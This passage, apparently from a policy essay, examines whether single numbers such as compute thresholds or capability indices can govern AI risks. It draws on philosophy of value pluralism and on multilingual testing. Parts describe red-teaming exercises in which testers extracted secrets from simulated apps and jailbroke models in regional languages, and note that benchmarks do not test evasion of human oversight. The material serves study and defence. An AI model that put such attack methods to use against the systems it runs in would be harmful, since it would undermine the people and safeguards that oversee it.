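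The Epoch Capabilities Index has exchange rates too, but they are harder to see because they change with the level of capability. When the index is fitted by least squares, as in the original paper, the effect of one extra point on a benchmark depends on how steep the benchmark's curve is at the model's capability level. With Epoch AI's published slopes, one point on the ARC-AGI puzzles counts as much as about 2.6 points on WeirdML for a model with an index value near 145. Near 160, where ARC-AGI is almost saturated, one point counts as much as about 0.6 points on WeirdML.

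### One number for four risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess:

- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale attacks on computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, usually shortened to CBRN
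- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee or control an autonomous model

A single figure for compute or general capability would stand for all four when the Commission decides which models the rules cover. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much popular benchmarks reveal about each one. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which tests the companies used, then chose five of those tests and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, with 194,955 questions in total.

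Researchers first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, using the Code's lists of 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as finding software flaws) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as making up facts). Prandi and colleagues compared three language models' labels with the human ones and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

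The Code does not specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so the team assigned them itself and added up the questions. The last column below shows how many questions tested the capability most central to each risk.

| Risk in the Code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on a central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
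| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

Manipulation seems well covered only because the category includes 104,640 questions on hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and 56,249 on discriminatory bias. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, because the labelling counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a factual mistake, such as a wrong date, is not manipulation. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control concern misalignment with human intent, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. No question tested whether a model could copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

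The percentages are approximate. One question can have several labels, so adding the labels counts some questions more than once. The study also counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, whose scored test has about 14,000, so most of that figure appears to be training material. Prandi and colleagues also calculate averages that weight the six benchmarks equally, which reduces the effect of MMLU's size. In these averages, hallucination still accounts for 61.6% of the questions in a benchmark, offensive cyber capabilities for 0.02% and CBRN capabilities for 0.004%.

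The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Prandi and colleagues left out programming tests, which may be relevant to cyberattacks, and SecureBio's biology test, although their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The study therefore shows only that widely used general benchmarks barely test for three of the four risks. It doesn't show that nobody tests for them, and Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations.

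An index made from such general benchmarks contains almost no direct evidence about biological weapons or loss of control. It could still predict these risks if one underlying ability governs performance on both tested and untested tasks. The study cannot show whether one does, because it classified the questions by topic and did not compare models' scores with their dangerous abilities.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, concludes that "a simple numerical score will not suffice" for a complete picture of a model's risks. A model can score below the frontier on general tests and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. A model with high general scores may also have weaknesses that appear only in a targeted test or when human experts try to break it.

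He recommends classifying models by general capability and by safety benchmarks, which test for particular harmful behaviour. In his scheme, even the cheap initial screening would look for warning signs of manipulation and loss of control. Developers of models for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would have to run the detailed safety tests however low the model's general score. But he considers only the cybersecurity tests fairly mature, and says those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, so a regulator in 2025 could not have replaced one general score with four equally reliable risk scores.

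Some risks depend on things that neither compute nor a capability score measures. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the Act that models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or scaffolding (the software and tools built around a model). The Commission's examples of systemic risk range from easier development of chemical weapons to large-scale discrimination.

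Even so, a compute threshold does not allow one risk to offset another. Under the EU presumption, a developer cannot make up for a high biological risk by showing a low cyber risk. An average of separate risk scores would allow that. If a regulator rated each of the four risks from 0 to 10, a model rated 9, 1, 1 and 1 would have the same average as one rated 3 on all four, although only the first might help someone build a weapon. None of the compute laws now in force uses such an average.

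Using a single threshold means assuming that all four risks deserve a closer look from the same level of compute or capability, which is doubtful. The revoked American executive order set its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data a thousand times lower than its general one. A common threshold is likely to be too high for some risks and too low for others, even if nobody thinks the risks are interchangeable.

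### Safety, fairness, privacy, work and democratic control

The objection is most serious when it concerns values. Some philosophers argue that certain values cannot be measured in a common unit. Even if they are right, a law might use a single number without trying to measure those values.

Some AI projects convert several values into one quantity. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project that trained an image generator to design inclusive public spaces. Over two years, participants from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts and combined them into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. They then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images.

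The training method required a preferred image in each pair, so the developers used majority votes to combine judgements on several criteria into one preference. In testing, people favoured the resulting model more often than the original, but they still often expressed no preference. Mushkani suggests that a neutral answer might mean that an image lacked information, its good and bad points balanced out, or people disagreed. A choice between two images does not record which of these reasons applied.

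A compute threshold does not put different concerns on one scale. Regulators can establish whether a model has passed 10^25 operations without deciding how much privacy a given improvement in safety is worth. If passing the threshold only opens an inquiry, it doesn't rank these values either, and examiners can consider each concern separately, using different evidence.

The duties that follow also vary, from risk assessment to incident reporting. In the draft that Vanschoren used, the Code's safety and security part contained 16 commitments. It called for several kinds of evidence, including question sets, simulations, expert attempts to break the model, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

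Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk has separate limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, with no exchange rate between them. An incident that injured 40 people and caused $900 million in damage would not meet the definition, because the law does not add the two harms together. Legislators may still have considered the two limits roughly equal in seriousness.

Mushkani argues that simplification is acceptable when its scope is limited, the people responsible document their reasons and keep a record of alternatives and dissent, and those affected can challenge or revise the result. The EU threshold does fairly well on scope, since it determines only whether extra duties apply. It does less well on the right to challenge, because developers can contest a classification but people harmed by a model below the threshold have no equivalent formal role.

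### What happens below the threshold

Defenders of the objection can accept that a threshold doesn't rank values and still argue that whatever falls below it will get less attention. Regulators have limited staff, so a rule that has them examine the largest models first also determines what they examine later or never. In practice, a threshold could therefore set priorities among safety, fairness and privacy even if no one has compared them.

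Even above the threshold, some concerns get more attention than others. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights, but the four risks that developers must always assess do not include discrimination, loss of privacy or harm to workers. Vanschoren observes that the Code emphasises security and misuse more than problems such as bias. The Code does list discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, so developers cannot ignore it altogether.

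The claim about neglect is weaker when other laws are taken into account. Many rules apply to AI whatever the model's training compute. These are some examples:

| Concern | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equality law; AI Act duties for high-risk systems in hiring, education and credit | Civil Rights Act of 1964; Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Privacy | General Data Protection Regulation | Federal health privacy rules; Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act |
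| Work | AI Act ban on most emotion recognition in workplaces; duties for systems that monitor staff or allocate tasks | General labour and workplace safety law |
| Democratic control | AI Act duties for systems intended to influence votes; labelling of deepfakes | Some states' laws on deepfakes in elections |

EU law covers a small model used to screen job applicants, even if it took little compute to train. American law is less uniform, but an employer that discriminates cannot defend itself on the grounds that its software was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

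A rule may go unenforced or may not apply yet. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover most hiring tools, while the Act's rules for the largest models already apply. This fits the claim that frontier models get attention first. But there is no sign that the compute threshold caused the delay, and data protection and equality law still apply to hiring tools.

In the United States, many of the older laws mainly address harm after it has happened, and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. The frontier laws, by contrast, require large developers to publish information about their precautions before anything goes wrong. Catastrophic risk therefore gets early attention that discrimination often lacks. The threshold alone is not to blame, since legislators could pass equally preventive rules for hiring software without changing it.

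The hardest concerns to place on one scale are those that no single model or use causes. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governing General Purpose AI* warns that a few companies could gain too much economic power, and that the values they build into their models could spread widely. It also warns that businesses might adopt AI faster than labour markets and schools can adapt. Examining one model at a time is unlikely to reveal these problems, and rules for particular uses would also leave much of them unaddressed.

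The worry that the threshold leads regulators to neglect these concerns is plausible but untested. The term "systemic risk" might lead people to think that regulators already deal with harm to society in general, when most of the detailed work concerns weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and control. To show that the threshold causes neglect, researchers would need to compare how regulators divided their staff, budgets and investigations before and after it took effect, and account for changes in technology and politics.

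## Value pluralism and what a single ranking loses

A regulator that divides its staff among the risks of biological weapons, election interference and job losses has to weigh different values against each other. Value pluralism is the view that several basic values exist and cannot be reduced to one. If pluralists are right, there may be no single correct ranking of AI models by overall danger, however good the data.

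### Many values, no common unit, no comparison

The best-known statement of the view is Isaiah Berlin's 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which describes human goals as "many, not all of them commensurable, and in perpetual rivalry with one another". Berlin opposed monism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* summarises as the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that the answer can be reliably found, and that all the true answers fit together. He thought that liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, even when everyone understands these values perfectly. He also denied that any one value always comes first. Grading all values on one scale, he wrote, would make moral decision "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

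Berlin thought decisions were still possible. He accepted compulsory schooling, which restricts freedom, because he thought ignorance was worse. He wrote that societies must weigh liberty against equality, justice, security and other values. In later work he recommended compromises that spare people desperate choices, and he called avoiding extreme suffering the first public obligation.

Machine learning provides an exact example of such a conflict within a single value, fairness. Suppose a bank's software flags borrowers who are likely to default. Half the borrowers in one group default, and a fifth in another. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags do default. It then wrongly flags 20% of the reliable borrowers in the first group but only 5% in the second. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, discuss proofs that no imperfect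 predictor can make all three rates equal across groups with different default rates. They would keep all the conflicting measures, because each one reflects what some people mean by fairness. They also cite a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several measures at once, as long as small differences between groups were acceptable. The conflict may therefore be small in practice, even though it can't be eliminated.

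Writers often run together three claims about values:

- Values are many, and none of the basic ones is merely a form of another.
- Values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of measurement.
- Values are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds, not even a rough one.

Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns against concluding that values cannot be compared just because they share no unit. Nobody can say that a fair tax is worth three times as much as the pleasure of eating a slice of pie, but people can often rank values or compare them roughly without a unit. In most choices between saving a life and enjoying a good meal, the life clearly matters more.

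The terminology is confusing because the legal philosopher Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" to mean "incomparable", which is a much stronger claim than having no common unit. Safety and privacy may well have no common unit, but an official might still reasonably accept a small loss of privacy for a large gain in safety.

In the *Introduction* to a book on the subject, Chang adds that every comparison is made in some respect. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, for example, though presumably not for writing on a blackboard. A capability index compares models by general capability. Someone who reads it as a ranking of danger or social value is comparing them in a different respect, and needs a separate argument for doing so.

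### The small-improvement argument

Raz gives the example of a person choosing between two successful careers, as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general argument, which Chang named the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two careers, it runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
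2. A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with higher pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. The two original careers are therefore not equally good either, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other.

The same reasoning applies to dangers. Suppose an official judges that a model useful for making biological weapons is neither more nor less dangerous overall than one that is good at manipulating voters. If the two were equally dangerous, a tiny increase in the biological danger would make the first model more dangerous overall. If the official still judges neither model more dangerous after that increase, the two weren't equal to begin with. No index can represent this result, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

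Some philosophers reply that one career is better but the chooser doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, think the word "better" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and in the same way there may be no definite answer to which of two careers is better. On this view, the argument shows only that our concepts are vague.

Chang accepts the argument but thinks most people draw the wrong conclusion from it. She proposes a fourth relation, in which two options are "on a par". Neither is better, and they are too different to be exactly equal, but they are still comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, but they don't seem equal either, since a slightly more creative Mozart would not obviously be more creative than Michelangelo.

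To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

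In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". The argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chang anticipated the vagueness objection, but Elson says her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

The dispute matters to a regulator because Chang believes that reasons cannot justify a choice between incomparable options. If two models are on a par, however, an official can reasonably choose to examine either one first and then commit to that choice. Adding error bars to an index would not help it show parity. Error bars express uncertainty about a model's exact position on a scale, whereas Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that even giving each option a range of values cannot represent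 parity.

### Three models and three concerns

Sometimes models are easy to compare on each concern, and the only difficulty is combining the results. Suppose a regulator scores three hypothetical models on each concern from 0 (no concern) to 10 (extreme concern).

| Model | Biological misuse | Election manipulation | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 6 | 9 |
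| Order, worst first | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | Z, X, Y |

One way to combine the three orders is to let a majority of concerns decide each pair. X is worse than Y on biological misuse and job loss, Y is worse than Z on biological misuse and election manipulation, and Z is worse than X on election manipulation and job loss. These results form a cycle, so there is no worst model. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

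A weighted index avoids the cycle. With equal weights, all three models score 6. If one concern gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, each choice of concern to favor gives a different worst model.

| Concern with half the weight | X | Y | Z | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 6.75 | 6.00 | 5.25 | X |
| Election manipulation | 5.25 | 6.75 | 6.00 | Y |
| Job loss | 6.00 | 5.25 | 6.75 | Z |

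Much smaller changes have the same effect. Weights of 34%, 33% and 33% make X the worst. Keeping the weights equal and raising X's biological score from 9 to 10 also makes X the worst, although the order of the models on every concern stays the same. Whoever sets the weights or the scoring scale therefore decides the result.

The example is deliberately extreme. If three models were ranked at random on each of three concerns, a cycle would appear in only one case in 18. Cycles would be even rarer if models that are dangerous in one way tended to be dangerous in others, but more likely with a longer list of models. Disagreement over weights is far more common, because it can arise whenever each of two models is worse than the other on some concern.

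### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

A better voting rule would not solve the problem completely. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The mathematics is the same when the rankings come from criteria, such as the three concerns above. The conditions then are:

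- The rule works whatever order each criterion puts the models in.
- If one model is worse than another on every criterion, it is worse overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each criterion orders those two, so a third model makes no difference.
- No single criterion always decides the result regardless of the others.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions and always give a complete ranking without cycles. Majority decision meets them but can produce cycles. Ranking by biological misuse alone prevents cycles but makes the whole ranking depend on one criterion.

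Awarding points for each place breaks the condition about third models. If the worst model on each concern gets two points and the next worst gets one, X, Y and Z all finish with three points. If Z's developer then withdraws it, X and Y are no longer tied, because X is worse than Y on two of the three concerns and so gets more points.

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule receives only the order of the models on each criterion. It does not apply to a weighted index, which also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Those gaps must be comparable across criteria. With equal weights, a three-point rise in biological misuse has to matter exactly as much as a three-point rise in job loss. The weights therefore set an exchange rate between criteria, which is the commensuration that Espeland and Stevens describe.

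The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when every criterion is scored on an interval scale instead of ranked, if nobody can compare a unit on one scale with a unit on another. Good measures of biological danger and job loss would still not produce a ranking until someone decided how the two compare.

Some indices also drop the condition about third models, because their weights depend on which other models are in the sample.

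Arrow's conditions are less compelling for criteria than for voters. Letting one voter decide every election would be unfair to the others, but criteria can't be treated unfairly, so legislators might decide that mass deaths always take priority over lost jobs. Berlin would object to such a fixed priority on moral grounds unrelated to the theorem. The condition that the rule must work for every possible set of orders is also less important if the criteria usually agree. Scores on capability benchmarks mostly do, so Arrow's theorem is less of a problem for an index of capability than for an index of harm.

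### Sen's partial ordering

Sen's alternative to a complete ranking is a partial ordering, which ranks two options only when there are adequate grounds to do so and leaves other pairs unranked. In its simplest form, it places one model above another only if the first ranks higher on every criterion.

Such an ordering cannot rank X, Y and Z, because in every pair each model is more worrying than the other on at least one concern. But suppose a fourth model, W, scores 2 on all three concerns. It is less worrying than the others on every concern, so a regulator can safely examine it last. A regulator that can examine three models this year does not need to rank X, Y and Z, but if it can examine only one, officials and the public have to argue about which one to choose.

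Partial agreement on weights can settle the order of more pairs. Suppose people accept the scores but disagree about how much each concern should count. If they agree that biological misuse deserves more than a third of the weight, X comes out worse than Z however they divide the rest. If they agree that it deserves more than two thirds, the complete order from worst to best must be X, Y, Z.

Sen also considers a choice justified if no alternative is better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The usual standard is stricter and requires an option at least as good as every alternative. By Sen's standard, a regulator with time for one examination may start with X, Y or Z, because none of them is worse than the others, but it could not justify starting with W.

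Partial orderings become less informative as the list of concerns grows. If the concerns were unrelated, the rankings on all three of three concerns would match for one pair of models in four, and the rankings on all ten of ten concerns would match for one pair in 512. A regulator that listed every relevant value might end up with a partial ordering that ranked almost no pairs of models.

Choosing freely between unranked options can also lead to bad results over time. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards that are strong against biological misuse, then replaces them with a set that is strong against election manipulation and not worse than the first. A year later it switches to a slightly weaker version of the original safeguards, which is not worse than the second set. Each decision was permissible, but the public is now worse off than at the start. Broome answers that someone who chose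 the second set over the original has also chosen it over any weaker version of the original. To adopt the weaker version, the regulator would have to renounce its earlier decision. In practice, it would need to keep a record of what it decided and why.

### The case for an explicit number

Governments trade values off against each other even when they refuse to put them on one scale. A regulator that assigns ten people to biological risks and two to election manipulation has judged their relative importance, whether or not anyone wrote it down. An explicit number lets outsiders see and challenge that judgement.

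Comparing costs with lives can also reveal waste. Suppose one safety programme prevents a death for every $1 million it spends, and another for every $10 million. Moving $10 million from the second to the first would save nine more lives. Officials who refuse to make this comparison out of respect for human life may never notice, and some people would die as a result.

A published formula may be crude, but it applies the same rule to every developer. Officials who rely on undisclosed judgement may decide similar cases differently, or listen most to whoever lobbies hardest. A developer told only that experts will weigh all relevant considerations cannot predict the outcome or easily show that the experts treated it unfairly.

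Philosophical doubts about common units do not refute this case. According to Chang, Aristotle denied that money measures all value but suggested that a stipulated unit might be good enough for practical purposes. She argues in her 1997 chapter that cost-benefit methods do not seem to need a precise unit of value. They do need the costs and benefits to be comparable, which many pluralists accept.

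Raz has a different objection: he thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it means to be someone's companion. He imagines someone offering a person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Citizens may feel the same way about an official who puts a price on a right. But Chang points out that people who would never sell a friendship would gladly pay to gain one, if they could, which suggests that they do compare the two and rank friendship far higher.

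A number can also help people cooperate when they disagree about values. One legislator may fear biological weapons, another the manipulation of voters, and a third the power of a few large companies. All three can support extra scrutiny above 10^26 operations without agreeing on which danger is greatest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a rule without settling the principles behind it. The Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill with no votes against, and it seems unlikely that all members had the same reason. A debate about how to weigh each danger might have prevented any law from passing.

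This kind of agreement is easier to reach on a trigger than on an index of harm. The three legislators can all accept the threshold because they don't have to agree on whose fear is most justified, as they would to set the weights in an index.

Openness about an index's weights helps less when a statistical procedure sets them, because there may be no judgement behind them to examine.

### Whether several objectives only postpone the weighing

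Some AI researchers avoid a single score by giving a system several objectives. They keep every option that no other option beats on all objectives, a set called the Pareto frontier. In the example above, X, Y and Z would remain on the frontier of worrying models, and only W would drop out.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, an essay on how to give AI systems values, accepts that this is better than a single score but argues that such methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". To act, the system must still pick one option from the frontier. It can use unstated weights, which bring back the common scale; break the tie arbitrarily, in which case the choice no longer reflects human values; or ask a person every time, though a person cannot review every decision of a widely used system.

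Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) reach a partly similar conclusion in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, which applies Chang's idea of parity to groups of people with different interests and unequal power. They say that developers must create a common measure for comparable concerns before they can responsibly trade them off in a system's design. Unlike Spizzirri, they see this as a task for public deliberation and dissent, so the choice of measure would be a political decision that people could later reopen.

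Spizzirri is right that a decision has to come eventually, and that keeping measures separate does not make resources less scarce. But his argument is weaker for regulators than for automated systems. A regulator does not always have to select one option, since it can examine every model on the frontier if there are few enough. Human review is also realistic, because even the number of models forecast to pass the European threshold by the end of 2028 is far smaller than the number of decisions a deployed AI system makes in a day.

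Some well-considered choices don't correspond to any set of weights. Suppose another model, V, scores 5 on all three concerns. Its weighted score is 5 whatever the weights, while the weighted scores of X, Y and Z always average 6, so at least one of them always ranks as worse than V. Yet V is more worrying than X on elections, than Y on jobs and than Z on biological misuse. A regulator might sensibly examine V first, even though no weighting would rank it first, because outside researchers are already studying the one obvious danger posed by each of the others.

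Postponing the weighing can also improve it, because the regulator may have learned facts that a legislator fixing the weights two years earlier could not have known. For example, the regulator may know that X's biological danger is easy to fix and that Y will be released just before an election.

### Pluralism applied to thresholds, indices and rankings

Pluralism gives little reason to oppose a compute threshold used as a filter. The threshold divides models into two groups without ranking the models within them, so two models on a par can both go to the examiners. Pluralists would have more reason to object if the examiners then reduced their findings to one grade, because that could rank one of those models above the other.

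A threshold that triggers expensive duties trades off safety against cost, but Berlin accepted such trade-offs. His view that the first public obligation is to avoid extreme suffering gives some support to laws that deal with catastrophes first. It does not justify ignoring everything else or using a threshold that is bad at finding the models that could cause catastrophes.

A capability index involves no value judgment as long as people use it only to describe what models can do. Whether abilities in mathematics and programming belong on one scale is a statistical question, and Berlin's argument doesn't apply to it. But the weights in an index of overall harm express how much each kind of harm matters, and if pluralists are right, there may be no correct weights for researchers to discover. A government could still adopt such an index, but it would have to present the weights as a political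 choice, give reasons for them and let people contest them.

A complete ranking of models by overall danger or social value is much harder to defend. It implies that in every pair, one model is worse or the two are exactly equal, which contradicts the small-improvement argument. If a published list ranked X, Y and Z in that order, the order would depend more on the chosen weights than on the models. Rankings on a single concern avoid this problem, as do partial rankings that leave contested pairs unranked. A regulator that needs to examine models in some order can still put X first, provided it explains that this is a decision about where to start and doesn't claim that X is the most dangerous model.

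## Local knowledge and what a central number leaves out

A regulator deciding which model to examine first has to know how people use each one and what goes wrong. Much of this information never reaches a central office. A nurse may notice that a chatbot confuses the doses of two similar drugs, and a Telugu speaker may get answers that stop making sense. Local knowledge is what people know about their own particular circumstances, and critics say that thresholds and indices discard it.

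### Hayek, Scott and Merry

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the facts it would need are scattered among millions of people. He mainly meant facts about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is sailing half empty, rather than scientific facts. He thought statistics could not convey such knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision.

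Yet Hayek's own solution relies on single numbers. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why. In his account, a price works because everyone who buys or sells tin affects it by acting on what they know, and then decides for themselves how to respond to it.

A compute total has neither feature. It results from one developer's engineering decisions, so the nurse's discovery cannot change it, and once it passes a threshold, the law prescribes the response. A capability index draws on results from many testers, but not on users' experience. Prices can also leave out harm to third parties, because a buyer and a seller can agree on a price that ignores it. AI safety laws largely address that kind of harm.

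The political scientist James C. Scott made a related argument about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials simplify what they govern so that they can see and control it from a distance, which Scott calls making it legible. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony measured forests by how much timber they held, then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species to produce more timber. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did poorly because the old forest had sustained the soil in ways the foresters had not measured. Villagers also lost the fodder, firewood and medicinal plants they had gathered there. Scott contrasts such schemes with practical know-how, which people acquire over years of doing something and often cannot write down.

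For *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how people developed international indicators on human rights, violence against women and human trafficking. Experts who had worked on earlier indicators had the most influence, and they tended to count things for which data already existed. Their assumptions shaped the categories, but readers who saw only a country's score could not see those assumptions.

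The three writers would disagree on a remedy. Hayek trusts markets to combine scattered knowledge, whereas Scott thinks large-scale capitalism simplifies as much as the state does. Merry would keep indicators but read them alongside close study of particular places.

Merry's account fits AI benchmarks well, because somebody has to choose their questions and categories. Scott's account fits compute thresholds less well, because his foresters did the damage when they replanted the forest to suit their measurements. A threshold that only selects models for examination is more like measuring the forest than replanting it.

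### Developers, deployers and specialist regulators

Developers know how to run their own models, so DeepSeek's engineers would probably have immediately spotted the testing error that put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the ranking by Hobbhahn and colleagues. Developers also know things that no test measures, such as how much AI helped their staff make a particular advance. Anthropic treated that knowledge as better evidence than the slope of its index.

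Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that put a model to use, know what confidential data it can reach, what instructions surround it and who is on the other end. An exercise by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2026) shows how much these details matter. In January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to extract secrets from seven simulated apps. The apps ran on only two models of about the same size, but some were much easier to break than others. Every tester got a secret out of at least one app in English and one in a regional language, while only six broke all seven in both languages. A score for the underlying model would be the same for every app built on it. The apps were simulations with deliberately varied defences, so the exercise does not measure how often real products leak.

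Regulators in fields such as medicine, finance or data protection know their field's rules and routines. Van der Geest's *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), an opinion piece from the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, describes a case in which such knowledge mattered. The Dutch tax agency used a fairly simple algorithm to select benefit claims for fraud checks, based on characteristics such as dual nationality and income. The agency wrongly pursued many low-income and minority families for debts, and some families broke apart under the strain. The algorithm needed so little computing power that no compute threshold would have covered it.

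Testing the algorithm alone would have missed much of the danger too. Under the agency's strict recovery rules, parents could lose a whole year's childcare benefit over a small paperwork mistake, so being selected for a check could ruin them. The Dutch data protection authority understood what officials were allowed to do with nationality data, but it did not fine the agency until 2021, years after the harm began, when it imposed a €2.75 million penalty for unlawful and discriminatory use of that data. The case is good evidence that risk depends on the setting, but it gives little reason to expect specialist regulators to notice in time.

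### What an average over ten languages hides

Speakers of languages that developers rarely test can find faults that an English test cannot. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt by public AI institutes and government offices to measure what English tests miss. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

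The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full test had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, and native speakers checked the translations, though some languages got only part of the set. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Human annotators then reviewed the answers and overruled the third model when they disagreed with it.

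On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes do not reveal which model is which. It would be easy to publish these two averages as safety scores, but they hide large differences:

- On jailbreaking, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.
- In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on a single type of harm.
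- On privacy, English did worse than other languages. It was about 8 points below the best of them for one model and about 14 for the other.

The last result means that English is not simply the safest language, so even one score per language would mislead.

The averages also depend on how many prompts of each kind the testers used. Of the 699 prompts, 251 involve jailbreaking. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 50% of those and 95% of the rest. If every prompt counts equally, its average is about 79%. With only 100 jailbreaking prompts, the average would be about 87%, even though the model's behavior would be the same. Merry had this sort of choice in mind, and readers who see only the average will not know that the testers made it.

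The exercise also tested whether a model can replace human judges. In six of the ten languages, the judge model and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers:

| Language | Answers on which the judge model and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge model rated it acceptable because of the warning. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge model rated this acceptable, but the human annotators thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

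Some disagreements came from local law. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the models into infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for infringement there. A score that marks each answer right or wrong for all countries cannot account for such legal differences.

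The institutes call their results indicative. The results come from one run per language, although repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent answers. Most languages had few annotators, and translated prompts are a poor substitute for prompts written by native speakers. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind today's best, which may have smaller gaps.

The newer exercise in Singapore suggests that the gaps have not closed. IMDA found that two of the four types of attack succeeded clearly more often in regional languages than in English. A third worked about equally well in both, and the fourth worked less often in regional languages. Vietnamese testers found a weakness that let them finish the easy tasks within half an hour, but the same approach worked much less well when they tried it on apps in other regional languages, such as Malay. A developer that fixes a problem in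 one language therefore cannot assume it has fixed the problem in others.

### Stereotypes that outsiders do not recognise

Affected communities know which words, names and assumptions cause harm where they live. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an exercise in which 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias. The organisers told them to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers.

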